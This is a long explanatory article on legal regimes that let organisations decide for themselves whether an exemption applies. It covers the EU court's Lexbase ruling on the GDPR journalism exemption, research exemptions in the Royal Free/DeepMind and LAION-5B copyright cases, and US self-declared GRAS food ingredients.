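Lexbase, run by Legal Newsdesk Sweden, sells access to documents about people and companies that have been through the Swedish criminal courts. The Court of Justice of the EU's *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026) describes the case brought against the company by a claimant identified only as ND. A court convicted him of an offence on 17 January 2011, and Lexbase published the judgment. He asked the company to erase his data, but the judgment stayed online until February 2024, when the company removed it under its own storage policy. According to Eriksson's *Efter förhandsavgörandet* (2026), he complained that Lexbase kept publishing information that the state had already deleted from its criminal records register.

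He sued in the Attunda District Court for 300,000 Swedish kronor (about €26,000) for breach of the GDPR. The company replied that it had a certificate and that the GDPR therefore did not apply. If that was right, he could sue only for defamation. The district court doubted that EU law allowed this, and in March 2024 it referred three questions to the Court of Justice:

1. Does Article 85(1) of the GDPR let a country create exemptions for purposes other than journalism, academic work, art and literature?
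2. If so, may a country leave someone whose convictions a company sells online with no remedy except defamation proceedings?
3. If the answer to either question is no, can selling unedited criminal judgments online count as journalism?

In September 2025 the Court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, argued against blanket protection for such databases (MLex, *Swedish law protecting criminal-record site conflicts with EU GDPR, court opinion says*, 2025). In its judgment of 9 July 2026, the Court answered no to the first two questions and, in principle, no to the third.

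### How the Court read Article 85

Article 85(1) requires countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, "including" journalism and academic, artistic and literary work. The word "including" favoured Sweden, because it implies that countries must also accommodate other kinds of expression. The Court accepted this, but pointed out that exemptions appear only in Article 85(2), which covers those four purposes and no others. In the Court's view, EU legislators allowed such large exemptions only because of the role these kinds of expression play in a democratic society. A country must fit other expression into the GDPR's ordinary rules. For example, the right to erasure has its own exception for free expression, which a company or court can apply to each request.

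The Court relied on the same text to answer the second question. Article 85(2) lists the chapters of the GDPR from which countries may grant exemptions, and it omits the chapter on remedies. That chapter gives people the right to complain to a regulator, to take the regulator or the company to court, and to claim compensation. Sweden may decide the procedure for using these rights but may not add substantive conditions, so it cannot limit people to defamation law. This reasoning seems to apply to newspapers as well, but a country can still exempt them from most GDPR duties, which would leave claimants with few breaches to sue over.

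The third question turned on what "journalistic purposes" means. Lexbase could have argued that it met the Court's existing definition, which comes from a 2008 case about Finnish tax records and covers disclosing information to the public in any medium. The Court now held that a broad reading cannot cover every form of expression, and it used the case law of the European Court of Human Rights to identify what sets journalism apart:

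- Someone edits or adapts the material regularly or professionally, or at least decides what to make available according to an editorial policy.
- Someone verifies the factual claims well enough to make them reliable.
- The work is subject to the ethical rules and codes of conduct of the profession.

Charging for access, working online or publishing criminal convictions does not disqualify a publisher. The sensitivity of the data matters later, when a court decides how much exemption a journalist needs. As in Britain, the protection also covers material that never appears in the story.

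Applying these criteria, the Court saw no sign that Lexbase edited the judgments or followed an editorial policy, or that press ethics codes bound the company. It did not fault Lexbase on accuracy, which would have been hard to dispute because the documents came from courts. The Court accepted that raw judgments may be useful to reporters, but held that supplying them counts as journalism only if they are intended exclusively for journalistic work, whereas anyone who paid could read them on Lexbase.

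The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute. The district court has to check whether Lexbase does any editing, whether ethics codes bind it, and whether payment is the only condition of access. If it confirms the Court's impression, the GDPR applies. The district court must then decide whether Lexbase broke the GDPR by keeping the judgment online, and whether the man suffered damage that calls for compensation. The press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-199/24* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) notes that the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. The parties returned to the district court in October 2026.

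### The case for certificates

Swedish defenders of certificates start from the familiar objection to licensing the press. A certificate depends on having an editor and a distinctive name, so officials cannot refuse protection to a site because the government dislikes its purpose. Publishers also know in advance whether they are protected.

The media trade bodies made this case in their responses to the government inquiry. TU (2025), which represents newspaper publishers, supported the balance between free expression and privacy that the Swedish government had defended before the Court of Justice, and described recent Supreme Court decisions against the certificate system as a kind of judicial activism. Sveriges Tidskrifter (2025), the magazine publishers' association, opposed any weakening of the constitutional laws and pointed out that the change would directly affect many of its members.

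The judgment gives them some cause for concern. A regulator or judge now has to assess whether a publisher edits and verifies enough and follows the profession's ethics. A lone blogger who has never signed up to a press code could struggle to meet the ethics requirement, which was not part of the 2008 definition.

The certificate system combined freedom from official vetting before publication with immunity from data protection review afterwards. The Court's ruling leaves the first protection intact, so Sweden can still issue certificates without reviewing applicants' websites, provided that a certificate no longer settles whether the GDPR applies. Sweden already judges some content after publication, since juries in defamation cases decide whether a disclosure was justified. The immunity also protected large search services, although Eric Leijonram, IMY's director general, says lawmakers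 stated expressly that certificates were never supposed to lead to search services on this scale.

### Judging purpose before the documents leave the building

The fear of advance vetting is better founded when publishers request documents from courts and prosecutors. Under Swedish secrecy law, an authority may withhold personal data if it expects the recipient to use them in breach of the GDPR. As long as a certificate exempted its holder from the GDPR, authorities could not use this rule to stop the holder from collecting judgments in bulk.

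Courts began to change course before the Lexbase judgment. In early 2024 the Malmö District Court refused a company's request because Swedish law left no room to weigh privacy against free expression in the individual case. In March the Court of Appeal for Upper Norrland released documents to a news agency on condition that the agency used them only for journalism and kept names, identity numbers and addresses out of its customer database. In February 2025 the Swedish Supreme Court (2025) granted a similar request from a company called Trobar, also with a restriction. According to *Experten om HD:s färska databasavgörande* (Gräsberg, 2026), the Supreme Court extended its case law to sensitive personal data in June 2026, in a case about the legal technology company Qura.

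*Nyhetsbyrå nekas få ut handlingar* (Kindbom, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an administrative court of appeal refused to give a news agency documents from the Swedish Prosecution Authority, relying partly on the Lexbase judgment. In such cases the court has to predict, before publication, what the applicant will do with the material. A refusal at that stage is much closer to what defenders of certificates warned about than a lawsuit over something already online. Releasing the documents with conditions is less severe than refusing them, since the agency can still report the case.

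### What the regulator and the Riksdag have done

IMY used to reject complaints about certified search services because it thought it had no power over these services. It reversed this view in May 2024, reasoning that EU case law had strengthened complainants' rights and that a categorical exemption left no room to weigh the interests in each case. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into Lexbase, relying on the Supreme Court's February ruling (IMY, 2025). It also investigated Krimfup, which publishes judgments and police investigation records and says it updates its database daily.

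The inquiry into MrKoll followed in June. In its letter to Nusvar, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked whether the company considered its search service to be journalism and, if so, in what way. It also asked whether the company had weighed its journalistic purpose against people's privacy. Applicants did not have to answer these questions to obtain a certificate.

IMY announced its decisions on 3 November 2026, Karpmyr (2026) reports in *IMY*, an article for the legal news site Dagens Juridik. It had received about 3,800 complaints against Lexbase, Krimfup, MrKoll and a fourth service, Upplysning. It concluded that the Swedish exemptions conflict with EU law and that none of the four has a journalistic purpose. It reprimanded MrKoll and Upplysning for failing to respect people's right to erasure, and Lexbase and Krimfup for unlawfully handling data about crimes.

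A reprimand is a formal finding of a breach and costs a company nothing directly, so the four companies keep what they earned while the certificates protected them. Compensation could cost them more, because many of the 3,800 complainants will have a reason to sue if the Attunda court awards the man a substantial part of the 300,000 kronor he is claiming.

The Riksdag has been slower. The 2024 inquiry proposed that ordinary law should be able to restrict search services where publication creates particular risks of improper intrusion, taking into account the type of data and the extent and purpose of publication. The Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Yttrande över betänkandet Personuppgifter och mediegrundlagarna* supported limiting the constitutional protection, but no further than necessary. TU argued that the Supreme Court's rulings had overtaken the proposal and asked for a new inquiry. In the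 2025–26 session, the Riksdag constitution committee's *Tryck- och yttrandefrihet, massmediefrågor* recommended rejecting every members' motion on the media laws, including those about search services. The committee was considering only members' motions, so this did not rule out a government bill. IMY's November decisions still rested on the precedence of EU law over the Swedish exemptions, not on a new Swedish rule.

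### What remains lawful

Certificates still exist. IMY's 2024 position concerns only search services that publish large amounts of personal data with no real selection. A certified news site that edits its material, checks its facts and follows press ethics can still claim the journalism exemption, even if it charges readers and names convicted people. A database of judgments may also qualify if it serves only journalists.

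Convictions are the hardest data for anyone else to publish. Article 10 of the GDPR allows their use only under official control or where the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, and any comprehensive register of convictions must be under official control. The GDPR places no such restriction on directories of addresses and phone numbers. IMY reprimanded MrKoll for how it handled erasure requests, which leaves open whether a directory could continue if it deleted people on request and had a valid legal basis for listing everyone else.

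## Research exemptions for patient records and image datasets

The Court of Justice rejected Lexbase's claim to be doing journalism after looking at what it did with its material. Research is harder to judge by how the data is used, because companies do real science and charities produce data that companies turn into products. In London, a hospital trust sent the records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, to test a medical app. In Hamburg, a non-profit association built an image dataset that companies used to train commercial products. The trust and the association each decided for itself that the law allowed what it did, and neither asked the people whose records or pictures it used.

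### Testing an app on patients' records

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often develops in hospital. A blood test can reveal it early, if a doctor sees the result in time. DeepMind built an app called Streams that alerted doctors when a result looked dangerous. The app used a standard NHS formula, not machine learning, to compare a patient's latest result with earlier ones.

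The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed in September 2015 that DeepMind would process patient records. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, these were partial records that identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024), two barristers who analysed the later court case, write that the trust sent most of the data in October 2015 and then ran a live feed until 29 September 2017.

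Hospitals in England owe patients a duty of confidence under case law as well as duties under data protection law. A doctor who sends a blood sample to a laboratory does not need to ask permission to share the name on the tube, because the law assumes that patients agree to sharing among the people who treat them. The NHS calls this direct care. The trust relied on this assumption for Streams, reasoning that an app for spotting kidney injury is part of treating patients.

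The trust classed the project as direct care, which was easier to claim than the research exemption. A hospital that wants to use identifiable records for research without consent needs advance approval from the Health Research Authority, a public body advised by an independent committee. Direct care needs no such approval, so the trust avoided any outside check before the project began.

DeepMind used the records to test the app before doctors relied on it, which weakened the trust's reasoning. A test may help later patients, but many of the 1.6 million people had gone home years earlier. In February 2017 Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health records, told the trust that direct care was the wrong basis for this stage. She thought patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way.

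The trust sent records going back five years, although the formula uses results from only the past year. It did have an argument for sending so many records, since nobody knows in advance who will arrive with failing kidneys and the formula needs earlier results for comparison.

### The regulator's ruling

The ICO acted after press reports, as it had with True Vision's filming, and ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists several shortcomings, including that the trust had not adequately informed patients that their data would be part of a test. The law firm note HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) identifies breaches of at least four of the Act's principles, concerning fair and lawful use, the amount of data, patients' rights and security. The trust's sincere belief that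 it was providing direct care did not prevent this ruling, because the ICO made its own assessment of the project.

The ruling covered only the trust. Under the 1998 Act, the duties fell on the organisation that decided how to use the data, and DeepMind was formally a contractor following the trust's instructions.

The ICO did not fine the trust, although it later fined True Vision under the same Act. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* suggests this was because a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which would have been hard to show. Instead, the trust signed an undertaking, a formal promise to change its practices, and Streams could continue to use the data.

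The undertaking required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for future processing, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust was using the live app lawfully. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) describes the measures the trust had to take. By then the ICO had no outstanding concerns about the app. Under the earlier formula, the chance of losing had been high, but the penalty was close to nothing.

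### One patient sues for 1.6 million

Compensation might have made the use of these records more expensive. According to Claims Journal (2024), Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. He used a representative action, in which one person sues for everybody who has the same interest in the claim. The procedure suits small harms spread over many people, since hardly anyone would sue alone for £100. If a court had awarded a hypothetical £100 to each patient, the total would have been £160 million.

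The Supreme Court had already made such claims difficult in *Lloyd v Google*, a 2021 case about the tracking of iPhone users. It refused to let one man claim data protection compensation for millions of people without showing what each had suffered. Prismall therefore sued for misuse of private information, a separate wrong, and asked only for what every patient could claim.

This approach avoided individual assessments, but the whole claim depended on its weakest member's case. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains that the judge had to ask whether the "lowest common denominator" claimant would fail. Some records may have shown little more than a hospital visit, and some patients may have spoken publicly about their treatment. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023 because there was no prospect of showing that all 1.6 million people had an expectation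 of privacy in the information.

In *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the Court of Appeal upheld that decision. The barrister Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, quotes the court's remark that such claims are "always going to be very difficult to bring". 5 Essex Chambers, in *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025), expects the judgment to end this kind of action. A patient whose record contained something intimate could still sue alone. Because the courts disposed of Prismall's case at a preliminary stage, no judge has decided whether direct care covered the test.

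### What the GDPR relaxes for research

The GDPR, which replaced the 1995 directive behind the Act of 1998, does contain exemptions for scientific research. Like the journalism exemption, they apply to particular duties:

- **Reuse.** An organisation may use data for research even if it collected them for something else.
- **Storage.** It may keep the data longer than the original purpose required.
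- **Sensitive data.** It may use health records and similar data without explicit consent where EU or national law provides for this.
- **Information.** If it obtained the data from somebody else, it need not inform people where this would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research.
- **Erasure.** It may refuse to delete data if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

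Countries may also limit people's rights to see or correct their data, or to object to its use, where exercising those rights would seriously impair the research. In return, Article 89 requires researchers to use no more data than they need, and to replace names with codes or remove identities altogether if the research can still succeed.

An organisation decides for itself whether its work is research, and the GDPR does not require it to tell the regulator. If it is also exempt from informing people, the decision is harder to contest, because those with a reason to object may never hear about the project. In medicine, ethics committees provide a partial check by reviewing many studies in advance, but a company that analyses its customers' data may have no such committee.

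Much therefore depends on what counts as scientific research, which the GDPR's articles do not define. A recital, which guides interpretation but does not itself create duties, recommends a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded research.

### The British definition

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 turned this broad reading into law. It covers "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. Technological development qualifies on the same terms. Only public health studies must also be in the public interest. The House of Lords had voted to apply that condition to all scientific research, but the government removed the amendment in the House of Commons.

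Despite the word "reasonably", this is an objective test, not a reasonable belief test. The threshold is low, however, and a company need not publish its results or show that anyone else will benefit.

The Streams test would arguably qualify, but the Royal Free would still have needed consent or approval to use identifiable records for research, because the duty of confidence applies separately from data protection law.

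### The EU's unfinished definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition of scientific research as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may support innovation, including technological development, and it "may also aim to further a commercial interest" (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*).

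The package would also make the definition more valuable to those who meet it. According to William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, reusing data for research would automatically count as compatible with the original purpose of collection.

The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the definition blurs the line between public-interest research and commercial exploitation of data, and fears that companies could use it for large-scale activities such as developing and optimising AI. The Market Research Society, a trade body for commercial researchers, reads the text in much the same way but welcomes it. In its *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Briefing* (2026), it expects its members to enjoy "the same legal privileges as academic research", although the Commission's text would still require them to aim to add to general knowledge and to follow ethical standards.

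Supporters of the wide definition reply that a company's study can be as rigorous as a university's. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, argues that purpose, method and contribution to knowledge should decide what counts as research, not who does the work. The official data protection bodies are less hostile to the changes than EDRi. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, their joint opinion broadly supported the changes on research but criticised other parts of the package.

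Parliament's two lead members on the proposal have put forward opposing versions. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, follows the OECD's definition of research and development. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, drops the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest. Other amendments state that developing and testing AI can be research, while some from the far left and far right state that it cannot.

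These positions are fairly close on company funding. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?*, a post on a copyright law blog, examined the 22 amendments to the definition and found broad agreement that commercial research can qualify. The main disagreement is about whether development work counts. One possible boundary appears in the recitals of a 2022 EU law on data sharing, which exclude research that a company does to develop, enhance or optimise its products or services. The EU AI Act's research exemption instead covers only systems developed for the sole purpose of research and development.

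The Omnibus itself contains two definitions of research. EARE, an alliance that campaigns for wider access to data, complains that the one for the Data Act, a law on sharing data, is narrower than the GDPR version. An organisation could then be doing research under one law but not the other.

An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed the definition from the proposal, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council's presidency then restored a text on research at the request of several governments. Under a June 2026 draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), researchers are expected to work autonomously and free from undue pressure, but companies can commission and conduct research on those terms.

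The same draft was unusually direct about self-assessment. The organisation using the data would decide case by case whether its processing was for research, and would have to substantiate the decision using the objective characteristics of the work. This amounts to an objective test, with the burden of proof on the organisation. It is unclear how a company would show that employees working on its next product were autonomous.

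The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with Parliament had not yet begun on 27 November, when Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutions, asked in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* for research to be defined by its method rather than its expected usefulness. If usefulness were the test, a study that only repeats an earlier experiment might not count as research. Until the Council and Parliament agree, the GDPR's general wording continues to apply.

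### LAION's list of 5.85 billion images

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a registered non-profit association in Germany that publishes free datasets for AI research. The best known, LAION-5B, contains 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a link to an image on the web with a description. Companies can use the dataset as freely as universities can, and London-based Stability AI used LAION's data to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

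In a press release, the German Federal Court of Justice describes how LAION made the dataset. CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, published a translation as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). LAION took the web addresses and descriptions of images from an existing American dataset and downloaded the images. Software then checked whether each description matched its image. LAION discarded the poor matches and kept the addresses and descriptions of the rest, so the published dataset contains no images.

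Downloading an image makes a copy, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to find patterns and other information.

| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Research organisations and institutions such as libraries and museums | Anyone, including companies |
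| For what purpose? | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| What access do they need? | Lawful access to the work | Lawful access to the work |
| Can the owner refuse? | No | Yes, and for online works the refusal should be machine-readable |
| How long may they keep copies? | As long as the research needs them, including to verify results | As long as the mining takes |

The main difference is that a company must leave out the works of owners who have opted out, while a research organisation may copy them anyway. The directive therefore restricts who counts as a research organisation. The organisation's main goal must be to conduct research, and it must either work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research or serve a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A company with decisive influence over the organisation must not get preferential access to the results.

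### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found his pictures in the dataset through a search tool and asked LAION to remove them. LAION's lawyers replied that it stored no images, and demanded almost €900 for making an unjustified claim. He sued over one photograph. LAION had downloaded a preview of it in the second half of 2021 from a picture agency whose website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

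The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024 under the research exception. It held that building a dataset can be research even if the new knowledge comes later, when somebody uses it. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with Stability AI, but the court found he had not shown that the company had preferential access to the results. The judges did not have to decide whether the general exception applied, but they doubted it because they were inclined to think that modern software could understand the agency's ban even though it was in ordinary language.

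The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, relying on both exceptions, as CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* points out. On the general exception, it held that comparing a picture with its description was already data mining, so the later training of AI models did not matter. Unlike the lower court, it assessed the opt-out by what was machine-readable in late 2021. Kneschke had the burden of showing that his ban met that standard, and he failed to do so. This is a heavy burden for a photographer because it requires evidence of what software could read four years earlier.

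The appeal court also accepted LAION as a research organisation. It regarded the dataset as applied research because LAION had made it through a methodical, verifiable process aimed at future knowledge. The court did not count commercial developers' ability to use the results against LAION, since an open-source project makes its results available to everyone.

The court applied both exceptions, so LAION did not need its research status to win. On this reasoning, a company could lawfully have made the same copy in 2021. Research status matters more now because more websites publish opt-outs that software can recognise, and only research organisations and cultural institutions may disregard them.

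Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to the AFP report *Datensatz für KI-Training*, published by Unternehmen-Heute, his lawyer argued that LAION had not mined data because it compared only one image at a time with one text. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and explained that the court must refer unresolved questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) expected a referral. The Federal Court will announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

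### Data laundering

A company that would risk lawsuits by scraping the web can instead support a university or non-profit that does the copying, then build a product on the result. In 2022 the American technologist Andy Baio popularised the phrase "data laundering" for this practice. Stability AI helped fund LAION's dataset and provided the computing power that academic researchers in Munich used to train the first public version of Stable Diffusion.

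The rule on company influence applies only if a company has both decisive influence and preferential access, and a dataset that anyone can download gives nobody preferential access. A company could therefore pay for an entire dataset and have a say in its contents, and the non-profit would keep its research status as long as it published the dataset.

One reply is that the company still has to do its own copying. LAION's dataset consists of links, so anyone who trains a model on it must download the images, and the research exception does not pass to them with the links. Katharina de la Durantaye, a law professor who advised a committee of the German parliament in 2026, explained that training copies works into a computer's memory at least briefly, and that developers usually store them for longer. A company therefore has to rely on the general exception and respect opt-outs. This reply does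 not cover models that academics train and then give away, because a company that sells a product based on such a model may never have copied an image.

Courts also disagree about what the general exception allows a company to do. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025), a Munich ruling on song lyrics in a language model, held that the exception covers copying to build a training dataset but not copying during training. If higher courts agree, a company that trains on LAION's list will need licences. Advocate General Szpunar takes the opposite view in a Hungarian publisher's case over Google's Gemini chatbot. According to Cornelißen's summary in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 is that the exception usually covers training as long as developers have lawful access and avoid obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. His opinion does not bind the Court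 of Justice.

LAION's defenders argue that open datasets allow independent research. OpenAI trained CLIP, an influential model that links images and text, on 400 million pairs that it did not publish. LAION set out to provide comparable material to everyone, including academics who could not afford to collect it. Outsiders can also inspect an open dataset. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. The discovery shows how little checking LAION had done before publication, but outside researchers could not have made it if the dataset had been private.

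Publishing a dataset also helps people who want to sue, because they can find out whether it includes their work. Kneschke could show that LAION had copied his photograph because the dataset listed it. In the Gemini case, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Publication does not, however, give photographers payment or a right to refuse.

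## Food ingredients that manufacturers declare safe themselves

An American food company can decide that one of its ingredients is safe without publishing anything or even telling the regulator. By contrast, Robert Kneschke could sue LAION because the association published a list of the images it had used. Food companies have had the power to make these safety decisions for nearly 70 years, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026). In August 2026 the federal government proposed requiring them to report their decisions.

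### Approved additives and exempt ingredients

In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval for food additives from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food. The law defines an additive as almost anything that becomes part of a food or affects its characteristics. A company petitions the FDA, which approves a particular use if there is a reasonable certainty that it will cause no harm.

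Congress excluded substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, from the definition so that long-established ingredients such as spices would not have to go through this procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Food Additives and GRAS Substances* (2026), qualified experts must generally recognise that the intended use is safe, although they need not be unanimous. They may rely on scientific studies or, for substances common in food before 1958, on experience.

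For a new ingredient, this test is in theory stricter than the one for approval. The company needs evidence of the same quantity and quality, and the evidence that establishes safety must also be public, because experts cannot generally recognise an ingredient as safe from evidence they have not seen. The test is objective, so an ingredient that fails it is an unapproved additive and the food is unlawful, whatever the company believed. But the company applies the test first, and can start selling as soon as it concludes that the ingredient passes.

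### Caffeine in alcoholic drinks

GRAS status applies to a particular use of a substance. The FDA had accepted caffeine in cola-type drinks, for example, but not in alcohol. Around 2010 it received reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people who had consumed alcoholic drinks with added caffeine. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013), the FDA asked four manufacturers whether they had determined that this use was GRAS, and none had.

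One company then submitted an assessment, which the FDA found insufficient. The agency sent warning letters to all four companies and threatened to seize the drinks. The companies appear to have removed the caffeine.

The objective test and the threat of seizure worked once the FDA acted, but the agency had no warning before people were hurt. Neltner and colleagues found no other case between 1997 and 2012 in which the FDA asked a company for an assessment it had not sent. The drinks were also unusually easy to identify as a problem. Most foods contain many ingredients, so investigators would struggle to trace an illness to one of them, especially if the FDA did not know that companies were using it.

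### Notices that companies withdraw

A company may choose to tell the FDA about its conclusion. From 1972 it could ask the agency to affirm that an ingredient was GRAS, which required a formal rule and public comment. In 1997 the FDA proposed a simpler system and began using it at once, but it did not finalize the rule until 2016. Under this system, the company sends a notice with its evidence, and the FDA has 180 days to respond, which it can extend by 90 days. The FDA may reply that it has no questions or that the evidence is insufficient. If the company asks the FDA to stop, the agency ends the review without a conclusion.

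Companies have good reason to withdraw a notice when a review goes badly. The FDA asks for missing information during the review, so a company can anticipate a bad outcome, and the agency sometimes suggests withdrawal to companies that do not answer. A company that withdraws avoids an adverse letter and may keep selling the ingredient, because its right to sell it never depended on the notice. According to *A Regulatory Mirage* (Ronholm and Hansen 2026), a critique for Consumer Reports, the FDA itself now lists this among the system's main failings.

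Two official counts show how the outcomes have changed. The earlier one is from *Food Safety* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The later one is from *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, FDA's economic analysis of the 2026 proposal.

| Outcome of notices for human food | 1998 to 2008 | 1998 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
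| No questions | 211 | 924 |
| Insufficient evidence | 16 | 17 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 41 | 203 |
| Still pending at the time of the count | 6 | 90 |
| Total | 274 | 1,234 |

If the two counts are comparable, the FDA sent only one more adverse letter about human food in 16 years, while companies withdrew another 162 notices. Some withdrawals were harmless, since companies resubmitted 16 of the notices they had withdrawn in the earlier period, presumably with better evidence. But counting only adverse letters would suggest that the FDA almost never doubts a company's judgment.

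The GAO found that a company could still market an ingredient after receiving an adverse letter from the FDA, although the agency could then take enforcement action against it.

### Who signs the safety assessments

The FDA has rules against financial conflicts of interest among its own reviewers. In 2010 the GAO found that the FDA had no equivalent guidance for the experts companies hire. A consulting firm that convened expert panels told the GAO's auditors it was confident that its experts were independent, but it did not ask the experts to disclose their investments.

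Neltner and colleagues examined all 451 notices that companies had submitted between 1997 and 2012 and the FDA had posted online. They recorded who had made each safety assessment, to measure how close the assessors were to the companies. A contractor rechecked a random 15% of the notices. Several of the researchers worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which has called for reform of the system.

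| Who made the assessment | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 101 | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 60 | 13.3% |
| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 290 | 64.3% |
| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0 | 0% |

The same people sat on many of the panels. Ten people filled 433 of the 1,004 seats, and 225 of the 290 panels included at least one of the ten. One person served on 128 panels.

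The study measured relationships and did not look for mistakes in the assessments. The paper acknowledged that it had not shown that any conflict affected a decision. The study also covered only the assessments that companies chose to send to the FDA. Unreported assessments could be worse, or they could be routine extensions of familiar uses.

A critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* replied that the researchers should be pleased that such an experienced toxicologist, a former editor of a leading journal, had served on so many panels. The researchers accepted that experience might help but doubted that there were too few experts, since one professional body had certified 1,200 food scientists. Their answer is fairly weak, because a certificate in food science does not make someone a toxicologist. The more serious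 concern is that a consultant who relies on repeat invitations has a reason not to disappoint the companies that issue them.

These figures are more than a decade old. In December 2022 the FDA published guidance on avoiding bias in panels, but decided not to make companies report whether their panellists were independent. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) concluded that conflicts of interest persist.

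### How many ingredients nobody reported

The most widely cited estimate is that companies had declared about 1,000 substances safe without telling the FDA. Pew Charitable Trusts (2013) used this figure in its campaign for reform. The estimate comes from a 2011 study, also led by Neltner, that drew on interviews with people in the food industry and a review of public notices. The FDA now treats 1,000 as the minimum, assumes a maximum of 3,000 without citing evidence for it, and uses the midpoint of 2,000 for its main calculations. If 2,000 is right, companies have notified the FDA of about 40% of the substances they have judged to be GRAS.

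A panel convened by the flavouring industry's trade association has separately cleared 1,740 flavouring substances that rely on the exemption. The panel informs the FDA of its decisions, but the agency does not review them.

In 1997 the FDA announced that it would audit companies' files at random, which could have shown how often their judgments were wrong. By 2010 it had done no such audits, and it had no list from which to choose companies that had never notified it. The GAO recommended random audits "or some other means" of checking assessments. It later closed that recommendation because the FDA had issued guidance on how companies should document their conclusions, a much weaker check. Its recommendation to require notice remains open in the GAO's records.

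Outsiders can petition the FDA to reconsider an ingredient. The GAO found that the agency had decided one of the 11 such petitions filed between 2004 and 2008. Petitioners also need to know that a company is using the ingredient.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm. The FDA could not estimate the monetary value of its proposal's benefits, and asked the public for data on illness and death caused by unapproved additives. It estimated that the proposal would cost about $10.5 million a year.

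### The proposal to require notice

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, directed the FDA to explore ending the practice of companies declaring ingredients safe without notifying it. The proposed rule followed on 11 August 2026, and the FDA is accepting comments until 9 December. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its main provisions:

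- **New uses.** A company would have to send the FDA its evidence for each new GRAS use, unless one of seven exceptions applied. One exception covers uses that the FDA has already reviewed without raising questions.
- **Withdrawn notices.** A company that withdrew its notice would no longer have met its duty to notify.
- **Existing ingredients.** For one year, companies could file a short form for ingredients already on the market, without safety data. The FDA would publish a list of these and could later demand a full notice.

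The proposed rule would not require FDA approval. A company could sell an ingredient before sending a notice and while the agency reviewed it. Officials defended the proposal in October as a way to learn what enters the food supply while preserving the exemption (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*).

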